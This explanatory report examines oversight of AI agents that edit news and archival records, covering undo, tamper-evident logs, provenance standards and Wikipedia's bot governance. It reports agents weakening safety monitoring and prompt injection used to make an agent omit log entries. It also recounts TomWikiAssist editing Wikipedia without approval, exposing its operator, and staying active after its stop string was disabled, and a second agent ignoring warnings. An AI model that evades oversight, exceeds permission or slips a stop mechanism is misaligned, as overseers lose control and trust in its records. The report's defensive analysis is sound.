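Similar problems appeared in Git itself and in a database. In Git, a colleague saved a change after the agent did, so a command to undo the latest change removed the colleague's entry from the project's history and kept the agent's. In the database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would not have revealed the lost row. For a library catalogue, a safer method is to reverse an entry only if it still contains the value that the agent wrote. In the experiment, this restored the old value when nobody had changed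 the entry since, and kept later corrections.

These were small tests on artificial files, and the later edits always came after the agent had finished. The tests don't show what happens when a colleague saves a change just as someone presses undo. The researchers also wrote the recovery methods for the experiment. The classification software only checks that someone has declared a way to restore the old state and, for some calls, that a saved copy exists.

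### Actions that happen twice

An agent can also cause damage while trying to recover from a technical fault. Suppose it adds a correction notice to an article, but the connection drops before the server confirms the edit. The agent cannot tell whether the notice went up. If it tries again, the article may have two notices, or subscribers may receive the same alert twice.

*UndoBench*, a 2026 paper by four independent researchers (Sah, Sah and colleagues), tested two small open models on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or updating a database. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when everything worked. When confirmation of an action went missing, they recovered properly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of runs.

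The best protection was a server that checked identifiers. If the agent attaches the same identifier to both attempts, such a server can recognise the repeat and ignore it. The three tasks whose servers did this had no duplicates, but the identifiers made no difference on servers that ignored them. The main results come from models far weaker than most publishers would use, although Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal work and recovery in two commercial models. A newspaper can prevent duplicate notes with any model by giving each planned note its own number and accepting that number only once.

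### Describing undo by its consequences

Few researchers have studied recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. The team searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably didn't miss a large literature. But the count of 27 is uncertain, because two people who labelled a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. *UndoBench* and the reversibility experiments, which both appeared after the survey, have begun to supply measurements.

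The 27 works also use "rollback" for three different things: correcting the agent's own stored information, reversing a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The third matters most for published records, and the survey found that it was the rarest. A newspaper that buys an agent with "full rollback" might get a feature that only resets the agent's stored information.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo of Lehigh University argue that developers should describe the consequences of an undo as well as the command. For example, reverting a file on a developer's computer does not retract software that the company has already released. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Only two described recovery clearly, and another 38 described it partly. One person did the main coding of the documents.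 The study covers only what the documents disclose, so some of the systems may have better recovery than their documentation suggests.

The command "restore previous version" doesn't tell an editor what will happen when an edit to a news article is undone. If the system described the consequences, the editor would know that the newspaper's own page will change back at once, partner sites will keep the wrong text until they accept a correction, and nobody can recall the e-mail newsletter. The editor could then see that the newsletter needs the most careful check before it goes out. Shi and DiFranzo likewise recommend more evidence and independent review for actions that are harder to repair.

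Some new designs build this into the software. *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps for reversing an action before it runs, so that a person can inspect those steps before approving the action. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool first saves the information needed to undo its action, because a deletion can destroy that information. Tools whose actions can't be undone, such as sending external mail, are labelled, and the software delays them until agents earlier in the queue have finished. *Cordon* (2026) makes reversible changes on a separate copy and keeps outgoing actions in an outbox until the whole task passes its checks. A newspaper's agent could use such an outbox to prepare a correction, the notice to partner sites and the subscriber e-mail together, and an editor could read all three before any of them was released.

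## Tests of audit trails and signed provenance

To reverse an agent's bad edit, a newspaper needs a log of what the agent changed. But anyone who can edit an ordinary log can remove the evidence of a bad edit. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. Signed provenance gives readers a similar check by attaching statements about a file's history to the file.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

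In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. To get an entry's hash, multiply the previous entry's hash by three, add the number of the article that the agent changed, and keep the last two digits. The first entry uses 00 as its previous hash.

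| Entry | Article changed | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 00 | 12 |
| 2 | 530 | 12 | 66 |
| 3 | 671 | 66 | 69 |

For entry 2, three times 12 plus 530 is 566, so the hash is 66. Suppose someone replaces 530 with 580 to hide the change to article 530. The sum is now 616 and the hash is 16, but entry 3 still contains 66. A program that checks the chain will find the mismatch.

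It is easy to find two inputs that give the same toy hash. Article number 630, for example, would also give 66. Nobody is known to have found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

Even with a strong hash, a chain has two weaknesses. A change to the last entry goes undetected because there is no later entry to check it against. Also, whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate everything after it. In the example, they would put 16 into entry 3, whose hash would become 19. The new chain is consistent, and the only sign of the change is that it ends in 19 instead of 69. Someone can detect this only if 69 was recorded beforehand and kept where the log's keeper couldn't change it.

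### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A person or system that keeps such a copy is an outside witness. The witness needs only a hash, but an auditor checking one entry in a chain may need to see many others, which could contain private information. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes of a batch of entries in pairs.

With four entries, the software hashes each one. It then hashes the first two hashes together, does the same with the last two, and hashes the two results together. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry. To prove that entry 3 was in the batch, the newspaper gives an auditor entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the witness's copy, without reading the other entries. In a batch of 1,000 entries, the auditor would need only ten extra hashes.

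The log's keeper can change an entry and build a new Merkle tree, but the witness's copy of the old root exposes the change. The National Research Council's suggestion of printing hashes in classified advertisements works the same way, because a publisher can't recall every printed copy.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several kinds of witness. They consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite enough for a company's internal audits. If two organisations have agreed on whom to trust, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). They consider a public blockchain worthwhile when the parties have no such agreement.

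A newspaper has no agreement of this kind with a reader who quotes one of its articles. But most readers would probably trust a national library, so the newspaper could send the root of each day's log to one.

Archives have tested shared witnesses too. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) describes Project ARCHANGEL, a British study from 2017 to 2019 that included the UK's National Archives. Its software stored hashes of records on a blockchain run by several institutions. In a test on a small collection of videos, the project used content hashes that, unlike ordinary file hashes, still worked after an archive had saved a video in another format. They come close to checking for what InterPARES means by an unaltered message. But the system could handle only 256 minutes of video, and every participating institution needed staff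 and equipment to maintain it.

### What Agent Flight Recorder detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that sits between an agent and its tools. For each action, it stores eight kinds of information:

- the action that the model proposed
- the automatic rules that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- the effects
- the sources that the agent had used
- the software versions
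- any other agent that had delegated the task

Logging the proposal and the command separately is useful for published records. If a model proposes to change one paragraph of an article but a faulty tool replaces the whole page, a log with only the proposal or only the command would not show where the error arose.

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its format varies between models and some providers forbid customers to log it. Other developers record reasoning where they can, since it may show why an agent chose an edit. A newspaper could omit the reasoning if the log contains the old text, the new text and the approval.

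The recorder links its entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries, and sends each root to a public blockchain. Each root depends on the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The entries' full content stays off the blockchain, and the recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so a newspaper could show an auditor three entries out of a thousand and keep the others private.

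The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 actions at ten positions, including the last two. They edited, deleted and reordered entries. They also forked the log, creating a second version so that the keeper could show different versions to different people. The table gives the share of cases that each method detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside witness |
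|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed only edits and deletions of the final entry. That was one of the ten positions tested, so the 90% depends on which positions the researchers chose and doesn't measure how much of a real log a chain protects. The Merkle tree detected these edits and deletions because the recorder had already calculated the root. Only the witness detected a fork, since each version of the log was consistent on its own. The test produced no false alarms. All these results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

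Recording an action took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, but every hundredth action took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to sign a root. Each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Sending the roots for 100,000 actions would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

The witness protects only the entries that its latest root covers. At one action per second, someone who took over the computer could rewrite up to 100 seconds of the log undetected. Batches of ten would cut that window to ten seconds but raise the lower price to $22.95.

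Bindschaedler and colleagues also planted failures in simulated logs and tried to trace them. A text search of the plain log for automatic rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches. Investigators with mature tools would probably do better than a simple text search. The researchers recorded a real agent only on five programming tasks, with 38 actions in total, and used those recordings to measure the recorder's speed.

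The recorder also doesn't log actions that bypass it. If an agent found a second password for the publishing system, edits made with it would leave no entries, and the chain would still verify. A newspaper could catch such edits by comparing its live pages with the log every night and investigating any change that has no entry.

### Covered and recoverable actions

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask what a log must contain for an auditor to reach a conclusion that would stand up to challenge. They propose five dimensions, which the table applies to a newspaper's agent.

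| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent updated an article but not what it changed |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the server blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The log has no field for the approver |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the editor who gave it the task |
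| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | Staff can alter entries without leaving a trace |

An action is covered if the log mentions it, but recoverable only if the log has enough detail to reconstruct it. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and the log has entries for 98 of them, but each entry contains only four of the eight required fields. Coverage is 98%, while record fidelity, the paper's measure of recoverable detail, is 50%. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its product logs nearly everything an agent does, even if an editor couldn't restore a single sentence from the log.

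One missing field can also make a set of rules impossible to check. Nian and colleagues allow three results for each rule: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log lacks the information to decide. If a newspaper requires the managing editor to approve every changed quotation but its log doesn't record approvals, every such edit gets the third result, no matter how many entries the log contains. So the newspaper needs to write its rules before it chooses its minimum log fields.

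The five dimensions also depend on one another. If someone can alter the log unnoticed, an auditor can't rely on it to answer the other questions. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against such changes from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 restricts staff to adding entries, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that outsiders can check.

### How strong the evidence for auditability is

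Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies. In the first, they used a program to scan the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program reported 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

These security flaws don't directly measure what the projects log. Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but a project could have many such flaws and still keep a detailed log. The program also placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence group.

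In the second study, software called Aegis intercepted each tool call, checked it against a set of rules, then allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person. It also added a signed entry to a hash chain. These steps took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which would add about five and a half minutes to Ruth Adler's project if the agent made one call for each of her 40,000 articles. Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made a call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the task, so Adler would still need to record that she had assigned the task.

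The third study tested how well an auditor can identify which agent wrote a piece of text when the log is gone. The researchers altered how several agents chose their words, leaving statistical patterns that an auditor with the right key could detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method matched 82% to 87% of the text fragments to the agent that wrote them. In a harder test, which removed everything that identified the agents, the score for matching text to agents was 21% to 24%. Other methods scored between 0% and 4%.

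A score that low is a poor basis for blaming a particular agent. The method also requires the patterns to be in place before the agents start work, and it can't show who approved an edit. It wouldn't help with a deletion either, because a missing paragraph has no words to examine.

The same research group developed the tools in all three studies, and nobody has yet combined them in a complete audit of a working system. Still, the results show that speed and cost are weak reasons for keeping poor logs.

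Guidance for organisations that use agents increasingly treats auditability as a shared duty. The agent's developer should build software that captures inputs, tool calls and results, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did. The organisation using the agent should protect the log from tampering and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their logs consistent. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act calls for automatic logs in high-risk systems but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

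### Why an agent must not write its own log

A hash chain protects an entry only after someone has written it, so if the agent writes the log, the chain will also preserve any false entries.

Zhong and colleagues found that agents often miss their own mistakes, so an agent can give a false account without intending to deceive. An attacker could also use a prompt injection to make the agent leave something out of the log. An agent trying to finish a task may also treat monitoring as an obstacle. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

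The publishing server should therefore create the log entry when it carries out the edit. It can copy the old and new text from its database, so it doesn't need the agent's description of the change. The agent can still supply a reason for the edit, as long as the log labels it as the agent's explanation.

Sterling (2026) builds this separation into a whole system in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*. Agents can only propose changes. A central component checks each proposal against fixed rules, and only this component can make the change or add to the log. Every decision produces exactly one log entry, and the entry for a refusal includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. Refusals are valuable early evidence for a newspaper. If an agent had tried to rewrite the same quotation 30 times, Adler could stop the run even though no readers had seen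 a change.

Sterling proves mathematically that a system of this kind enforces its rules and records every decision. The proof covers an idealised version of the software, and Sterling recommends additional safeguards because real programs contain bugs. The proof also can't show that the rules are good. If a rule allowed agents to overwrite quotations, the system would still enforce that rule and record every decision.

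The log should be kept separate from the newspaper's staff as well as from the agent. An editor who approved an embarrassing change has a motive to alter the log, and so does the newspaper if someone sues it. An outside witness solves this problem.

### Signed statements attached to a file

A log on a newspaper's server is little use to someone who finds one of the newspaper's photographs on another website. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members are mostly technology companies, publishes a standard for attaching a file's history to the file. The coalition calls the attached information Content Credentials.

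Suppose an agent corrects the colours in a scanned photograph from a newspaper's archive. The editing software saves the new image with a manifest, a package of statements about the file. The manifest can contain:

- the action, its date and time, and the software that performed it
- whether AI was involved
- a reference to the original scan and any manifest it already had
- a hash that ties the statements to the new image

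The software then signs these statements with the newspaper's private key. When a reader opens the photograph in a compatible program, the program recalculates the image's hash and checks the signature. It can also look up the newspaper's certificate, which links the key to its owner, on a list of trusted issuers. If someone has changed the picture or the statements since the newspaper signed them, the check fails.

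Murray and Sternfeld report that Google's Pixel 10 phones, Ring doorbell cameras, some Sony cameras and several Adobe programs support Content Credentials to some extent. These products deal mainly with photographs and video, so for an article's text, a newspaper would probably still rely on its log and visible correction notes.

Manifests can also record approval less precisely than an archive's own metadata. *TCR4CAP* (2026), a draft from the US Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), compares C2PA with PREMIS, the archival metadata standard. PREMIS can link a person to an edit in the role of human reviewer. According to the draft, C2PA has no such role, so the reviewer would appear in a general description or possibly in a statement about AI use. An archive that needs to know who authorised an edit should therefore also record the approval in its own system.

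### What libraries and archives ask for

FADGI's draft, which came out in August 2026, helps libraries, archives and museums document whether their digital collections are authentic. It sets out six areas of work:

- awareness and planning
- protection against tampering
- the link between metadata and content
- the recording of AI use
- the information that users receive
- independence from particular systems

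Each area has four levels. An institution first plans what it needs, then sets up procedures, then requires everyone to follow the same standards, and finally tests whether they work.

At the first level, an institution decides what to record about AI use and may note that no AI was involved. At the second level, its records identify the action, the AI system and the person or software responsible. The third level requires structured fields, such as the model's version and the extent of human involvement. At the fourth, the institution checks these fields and separates verified facts from claims it can't confirm.

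The draft also distinguishes three degrees of AI involvement. Correcting a photograph's colours would be AI-assisted, rewriting passages of an existing article would be AI-modified, and drafting an article from a prompt would be AI-generated. The silent update to the cost of the swimming pool would be AI-modified, because the agent changed the article's meaning. The label should depend on what changed, since editing two digits can matter more than correcting the colours of a whole image.

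FADGI doesn't require institutions to adopt C2PA. Those that don't need outside certificates may prefer to extend their existing PREMIS records. FADGI advises institutions to test whichever approach they choose, for example by deliberately altering a file and checking whether the system detects the change. If the same information exists inside the file, in a database and in a separate document, the institution should decide in advance which copy takes precedence.

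In a white paper published by the Library of Congress in 2026, Murray and Sternfeld advise libraries, archives and museums to fund research, work together, press technology companies to meet archival needs, and share their results openly, including lessons from experiments. They treat C2PA as an addition to existing archival practice. In an April webinar, they explained that the working group behind the paper also sends comments to C2PA so that the standard suits long-term preservation.

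Some basic uses of signed provenance are still being worked out. *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* (Potter, Brador and Murray, 2025) lists questions that the group is exploring, including how an archive could use C2PA to certify that an online copy is accurate and complete, and how to prove that a redacted record is authentic. A newspaper that removed a name under a court order would face the second problem, because it would have to show that it had removed only the name.

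### When someone strips the metadata

The easiest way to defeat a manifest is to remove it. A screenshot copies the picture without its manifest, and social media sites often discard the manifest when they compress an image. FADGI describes complete removal as the most common form of tampering with this kind of information, though it often happens by accident.

A missing manifest is hard to interpret. The photograph may never have had one, a website may have dropped it automatically, or a forger may have deleted it to hide a change. The newspaper may also have left it out to protect someone. Murray and Sternfeld warn that such metadata can reveal who took a picture, when and where, which could endanger the photographer or the people in the picture.

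Missing metadata is more informative when readers know what to expect. If a newspaper announced that it signed every photograph on its website, an unsigned copy on that site would be suspicious. An unsigned copy elsewhere would still prove little, but a reader could compare it with the newspaper's version. The comparison works only if the newspaper preserves that version and makes it easy to find.

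Archives have long had this problem. Murray and Sternfeld note that by the 2010s, archives' provenance records were often accurate internally but invisible once a file had spread across the web. Archives can also break the link between a file and its provenance themselves, for example by converting an image to a new format that the old manifest no longer matches. FADGI asks institutions to decide before a conversion how they will carry the information over to the new file, and to check afterwards that it is still associated with the right file.

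A signature can also be valid but misleading. Someone who steals a newspaper's signing key can attach a false history to any file, and the file will pass ordinary checks until the issuer revokes the key's certificate.

### Accurate records of wrong edits

If the newspaper had used all of these methods when its agent updated the swimming pool article, the server would have recorded the old figure, the new figure and the editor's request. A national library would hold the root for that day's log, and the newspaper could have signed the new version. Every check would succeed even though the article misreports what the finance director said in March.

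A tamper-evident log can show what the server recorded and whether anyone has altered the entry since, and a signed manifest can show what the holder of a key stated about a file. Neither proves that the content was true or that the change was right. Murray and Sternfeld leave it to researchers and subject experts to judge whether a source's contents are true. They worry that readers will treat an automatic confirmation of a file's history as an endorsement of the file.

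With these methods, a resident whose complaint quoted the old figure could ask an auditor to confirm that the article once contained it. The editor would then have to explain why the newspaper changed the figure without a note. Without a reliable log, the resident and the editor might never agree on what the article originally said.

### How long to keep the log

A reader may question an edit decades after an agent made it. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* sets no fixed retention period for government agencies' prompts and drafts. Agencies should base the period on the value of the final record and the risks involved. They can usually discard prompts and rough drafts for routine documents, but may need to keep them if the AI's output contributed to an important decision or became the final record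 with little human input. An agency that can't keep prompts it needs as evidence may have to reconsider using AI for the task.

The National Archives of Australia's *AFDA Express Version 2* (2019) sets retention rules for technology records. Minimum periods for event logs come from the government's security manual, which recommends keeping them for the life of the system or longer where practical. But *AFDA Express* requires agencies to permanently preserve their master control records, which include the registers, indexes and other metadata that people need to find and understand records over time.

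An agent's edit log is technically an event log, but someone in 2050 may need it to find out what an article said in 2026. The safer choice is to treat it like control metadata and keep it at least as long as the article, even if the newspaper replaces its publishing system. Storage is unlikely to be a problem. At 512 bytes per entry, the log for Adler's 40,000 notes would take up about 20 megabytes, plus any stored article text.

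Signatures need attention over such a long period because certificates expire and the services that check them may close. FADGI asks institutions to have a procedure for checks that fail or give no clear result. A witness's dated copy of the log's root would help by showing that the entries already existed on that date.

Keeping a log for decades also means keeping any personal details in it. The encryption in Agent Flight Recorder lets a publisher make old content unreadable by destroying keys, but destroying the key to one entry is not enough, because the software can recalculate it from a key that covers the whole batch. A newspaper that expects requests to erase names should encrypt each name with an independent key, so that it can destroy one key without losing the rest of the log.

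## How Wikipedia and publishing platforms govern machine editors

Wikipedia has allowed programs, which its volunteers call bots, to edit its articles since 2002. One of the first turned US census data into short articles about American towns, and by 2013 another had created a million brief articles across several language editions. Bot edits, the rules for bots and the arguments about them are almost all public, so outsiders have more than twenty years of evidence on how limits, logs and undo work together.

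### How a bot gets approval

Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, defines a bot as a program that needs no further human decisions once it is running. The policy is stricter with bots than with people because bots can edit much faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do severe damage. It covers the English edition, and other editions may set their own rules.

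Anyone who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia must first file a public request that states exactly what it will do and shows that other editors support the task. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers approved by the community to oversee bots, discuss the request with the operator and other interested editors. A member then usually allows a short trial, though the group can skip it if the task is simple and uncontroversial. After a trial, the operator must review the edits and repair any mistakes. The group can approve the task, decline it or extend the trial.

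A bot's approval covers only the task in the request. A completely new task usually needs a new request, and approval lapses if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years.

Trials limit the damage from a faulty bot better than speed limits do. In an August 2008 discussion on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*, 2008), an editor complained that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. That is about eight edits a minute, well under the policy's normal maximum of 20 a minute. Another editor replied that trials typically stopped at 50 or 100 edits. At the faulty bot's speed, a trial of 100 edits would have ended after about 12 minutes.

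Even so, a speed limit gives people some time to react. At 20 edits a minute, Ruth Adler's agent would need about 33 hours to add 40,000 notes, and each batch of 500 would take 25 minutes.

### The operator, the account and the off switch

A Wikipedia bot must edit from its own account, whose name usually ends in "Bot". Its user page must identify the operator, who is responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage. Only an editor who is already an administrator may run a bot with administrator powers.

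When a bot makes edits at another editor's request, its operator must verify the requester's identity and publish their username, typically in the edit summary, the short explanation saved with each edit. Wikipedia's bot policy also requires "competence" from the requester, meaning the skill and knowledge to stay within what the community has agreed. Archivists would recognise the idea, although on Wikipedia the authority comes from agreement among volunteers rather than a post in an organisation.

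Once the group has approved a bot, its account normally receives a "bot" flag, which hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes. Without the flag, thousands of routine edits could bury the ones that volunteers need to check. But the flag also means fewer people look at a bot's edits as they happen, so the trial has to catch most of the problems.

Any Wikipedia administrator can block an account that runs automated tasks without approval. Operators expect approved bots to be blocked too if they malfunction. The editor Taavi asks administrators, on a bot's user page copied in 2025, to block the bot if it malfunctions, and explains how to do so without blocking other bots on the same servers. Some operators add a page that other editors can change to switch the bot off. These controls work from outside the bot, so they don't depend on its software behaving correctly.

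### Edits that need a person's judgement

Wikipedia's bot policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context. Its examples include correcting spelling, grammar and punctuation, and converting between British and American English. A bot could wrongly correct a misspelling that is part of a quotation or a title.

Exceptions are possible if the operator can show in advance that there will be no mistakes, for instance with a complete list of the intended changes, or if the community accepts a certain error rate, as it does for bots that revert vandalism. Adler's list of link notes might meet the first condition. Her original plan to standardise the councillor's name would fail both, because an agent would have to decide whether each "Liz" was a mistake.

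Bots should not assign people to categories, and a human must check the list of affected articles before a bot adds a sensitive category. An article in the wrong category can imply something false about a living person, as a bad entry in Adler's name index could.

The policy also discourages edits that change an article's underlying code without changing anything readers see or helping to run the site. Such edits clutter the page's history and take up reviewers' time. A newspaper's log would have the same problem if an agent tidied the formatting of every article it opened.

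### A history that readers can see

Wikipedia stores a new revision each time someone saves an edit. The page history shows each revision's time, account and edit summary, and any reader can open an old revision or compare it with a later one. To undo a bad edit, an editor saves the earlier text as a new revision, so the history keeps both the mistake and the repair, along with the name of each account involved.

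This is a much better audit trail than most publishers offer. If Wikipedia had hosted the swimming pool article, the resident could have linked to the March revision and shown exactly when the figure changed. The log isn't complete, because administrators can hide some revisions, such as those that contain private information. But Wikipedia lets anyone download copies of its database, and people who keep old copies could detect later attempts to rewrite the history, although nobody has to keep or check them.

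A public edit history makes it possible to undo a bad edit, but a person or a bot still has to find it. ClueBot NG uses machine learning to find and revert vandalism on the English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2011, it stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker compared these outages with normal operation to measure how much the bot contributed. Without it, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long, but people using other tools did eventually revert them.

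The study is a natural experiment on one bot, and Wikipedia's tools have changed since 2011. It also concerns vandalism, which is usually easier to recognise than a plausible wrong date. Still, it suggests that Wikipedia could manage without its main automatic safeguard for a while because it had other layers of review, which a newspaper with one editor and one agent lacks.

Bots can also undo one another's work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, studied Wikipedia bots from 2001 to 2010 and found that even fairly simple ones can interact in complex ways. Over those ten years, bots on the English edition each reverted other bots an average of 105 times. Geiger and Halfaker examined the same behaviour later in 2017 and concluded that most of these reverts were routine maintenance, such as updating links after someone had moved a page, and that genuine conflicts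 were rare. They could tell the difference partly by reading the bots' edit summaries, which is a good argument for including a reason in every log entry.

### TomWikiAssist

All of these rules depend on the operator asking for permission. In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers had to deal with an AI agent whose operator had not asked for it.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of an AI agent that began editing Wikipedia under that name in the first week of March, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude and used OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work without step-by-step instructions. According to the agent's blog post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it changed existing pages and created several articles, including ones on Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable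 Oversight. The Long Bets article was competent enough to pass a quick check.

Volunteers who review new articles recognised the style as AI-generated and raised the problem on 6 March. According to ForkLog, the editor SecretSpectre noticed the account first and contacted it, and the agent immediately replied that it was an AI. It also stated on its user page that it was responsible for the accuracy of its work. Under the bot policy, an agent can't take over that responsibility from its operator.

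One editor then posted a string of characters designed to stop the agent by triggering Claude's safety features, and the agent went silent. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

A blocked user can normally still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss the account's conduct. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its talk page what it was for. The agent replied at length and named its alleged operator, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing editors' identities. Another editor tried the stop string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent then posted a complaint there accusing the editor of harassment and incivility, after which it lost access to the talk page too.

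The editor later searched the agent's public code and found that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. The stop string worked only as long as the agent's software responded to it. The block worked both times it was needed, first for articles and then for the talk page, because Wikipedia's servers enforced it.

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, operated the agent. He had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked important material the agent could add, and that the editors had overreacted. Jacobs also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience,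 so its blog posts are weak evidence of what it would have done on its own.

In a post on 12 March, the agent called the block fair because it had edited at scale without seeking approval. But it objected that its edits were accurate and cited sources, and that no particular mistake had led to the block. It also claimed to have been editing "for weeks", which is hard to reconcile with an account that started in March and had attracted attention by 6 March.

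Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval before a bot edits because volunteers can't check every change afterwards. The requirement applies even if every edit is accurate. A newspaper could likewise stop an agent that had altered articles without permission, even if no one had found an error in them.

In its posts, the agent also objected to being asked whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, calling this "a question about agency". The editors wanted to know who would answer for the edits and repair them. An approved bot has to give that information on its user page before it starts editing. Here, the editors had only the agent's word for who was behind it, and they couldn't safely act on a name it might have made up.

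### The guideline of March 2026

Lebleu also proposed the guideline that most reports describe as Wikipedia's ban on AI. Editors adopted it on 20 March, about two weeks after the agent attracted attention, so it can't have been the reason for the block. Some coverage makes this order unclear. Gizmodo, for example, judges the agent against the new guideline's exceptions before explaining that the block predated the guideline.

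A narrower guideline, which editors had adopted on 24 November 2025, was already in force in early March. The guideline was that people should not use language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). TomWikiAssist's new articles and its changes to existing ones all broke the bot policy, but only the new articles also broke this guideline.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, under separate rules. On 22 March, the first exception covered "refinements". By 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026)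 quoted the guideline, editors had narrowed it to "basic copyedits".

Reports describe the vote differently. Quartz, citing 404 Media and The Verge, gives a count of 40 to 2, while *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. These accounts can both be true. Wikipedia's editors make such decisions by weighing arguments until they reach a consensus, so the count matters less than it would in an election. Lebleu told 404 Media that an earlier guideline had seemed unlikely to last because editors were divided about AI, but that "the mood was shifting" towards worry, according to *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026).

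The guideline limits what text may go into an article, even if a person pastes it in by hand. The bot policy limits who may edit automatically, so an agent that only deleted sentences would still need approval as a bot, even though it might comply with the guideline.

The guideline includes a warning that language models can do more than an editor asked and change a passage so that its sources no longer support it. Wu and Wu found the same kind of mistake when they tested office agents. The mistake is particularly harmful on Wikipedia because the footnote stays in place and makes the altered sentence look well sourced.

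### What has changed since the block

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. According to The Wikipedian, it was changing articles on a range of subjects, ignoring warnings and hiding its location behind home internet connections. It stopped when editors confronted it, and they blocked it.

Neither account edited fast enough to stand out. Wikipedia's older rules against bot-like editing focus on speed and volume, but an AI agent can work at a person's pace. Some editors argued that the existing rules covered this kind of editing anyway. Others thought it hardly mattered whether an account was run by an agent or by a person pretending to be one, because the community would treat both the same way.

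Since then, Wikipedia has added more automatic checks. In September 2026, its edit filter, which compares each edit with a list of conditions, began checking for citations that may have come from AI. It had been checking for AI-generated text since December 2025. Also in September 2026, the English edition began warning people who paste text containing traces of a chatbot, and other editions followed in October. The warning appears in Wikipedia's visual editor, so it won't reach an agent that sends its edits straight to the server.

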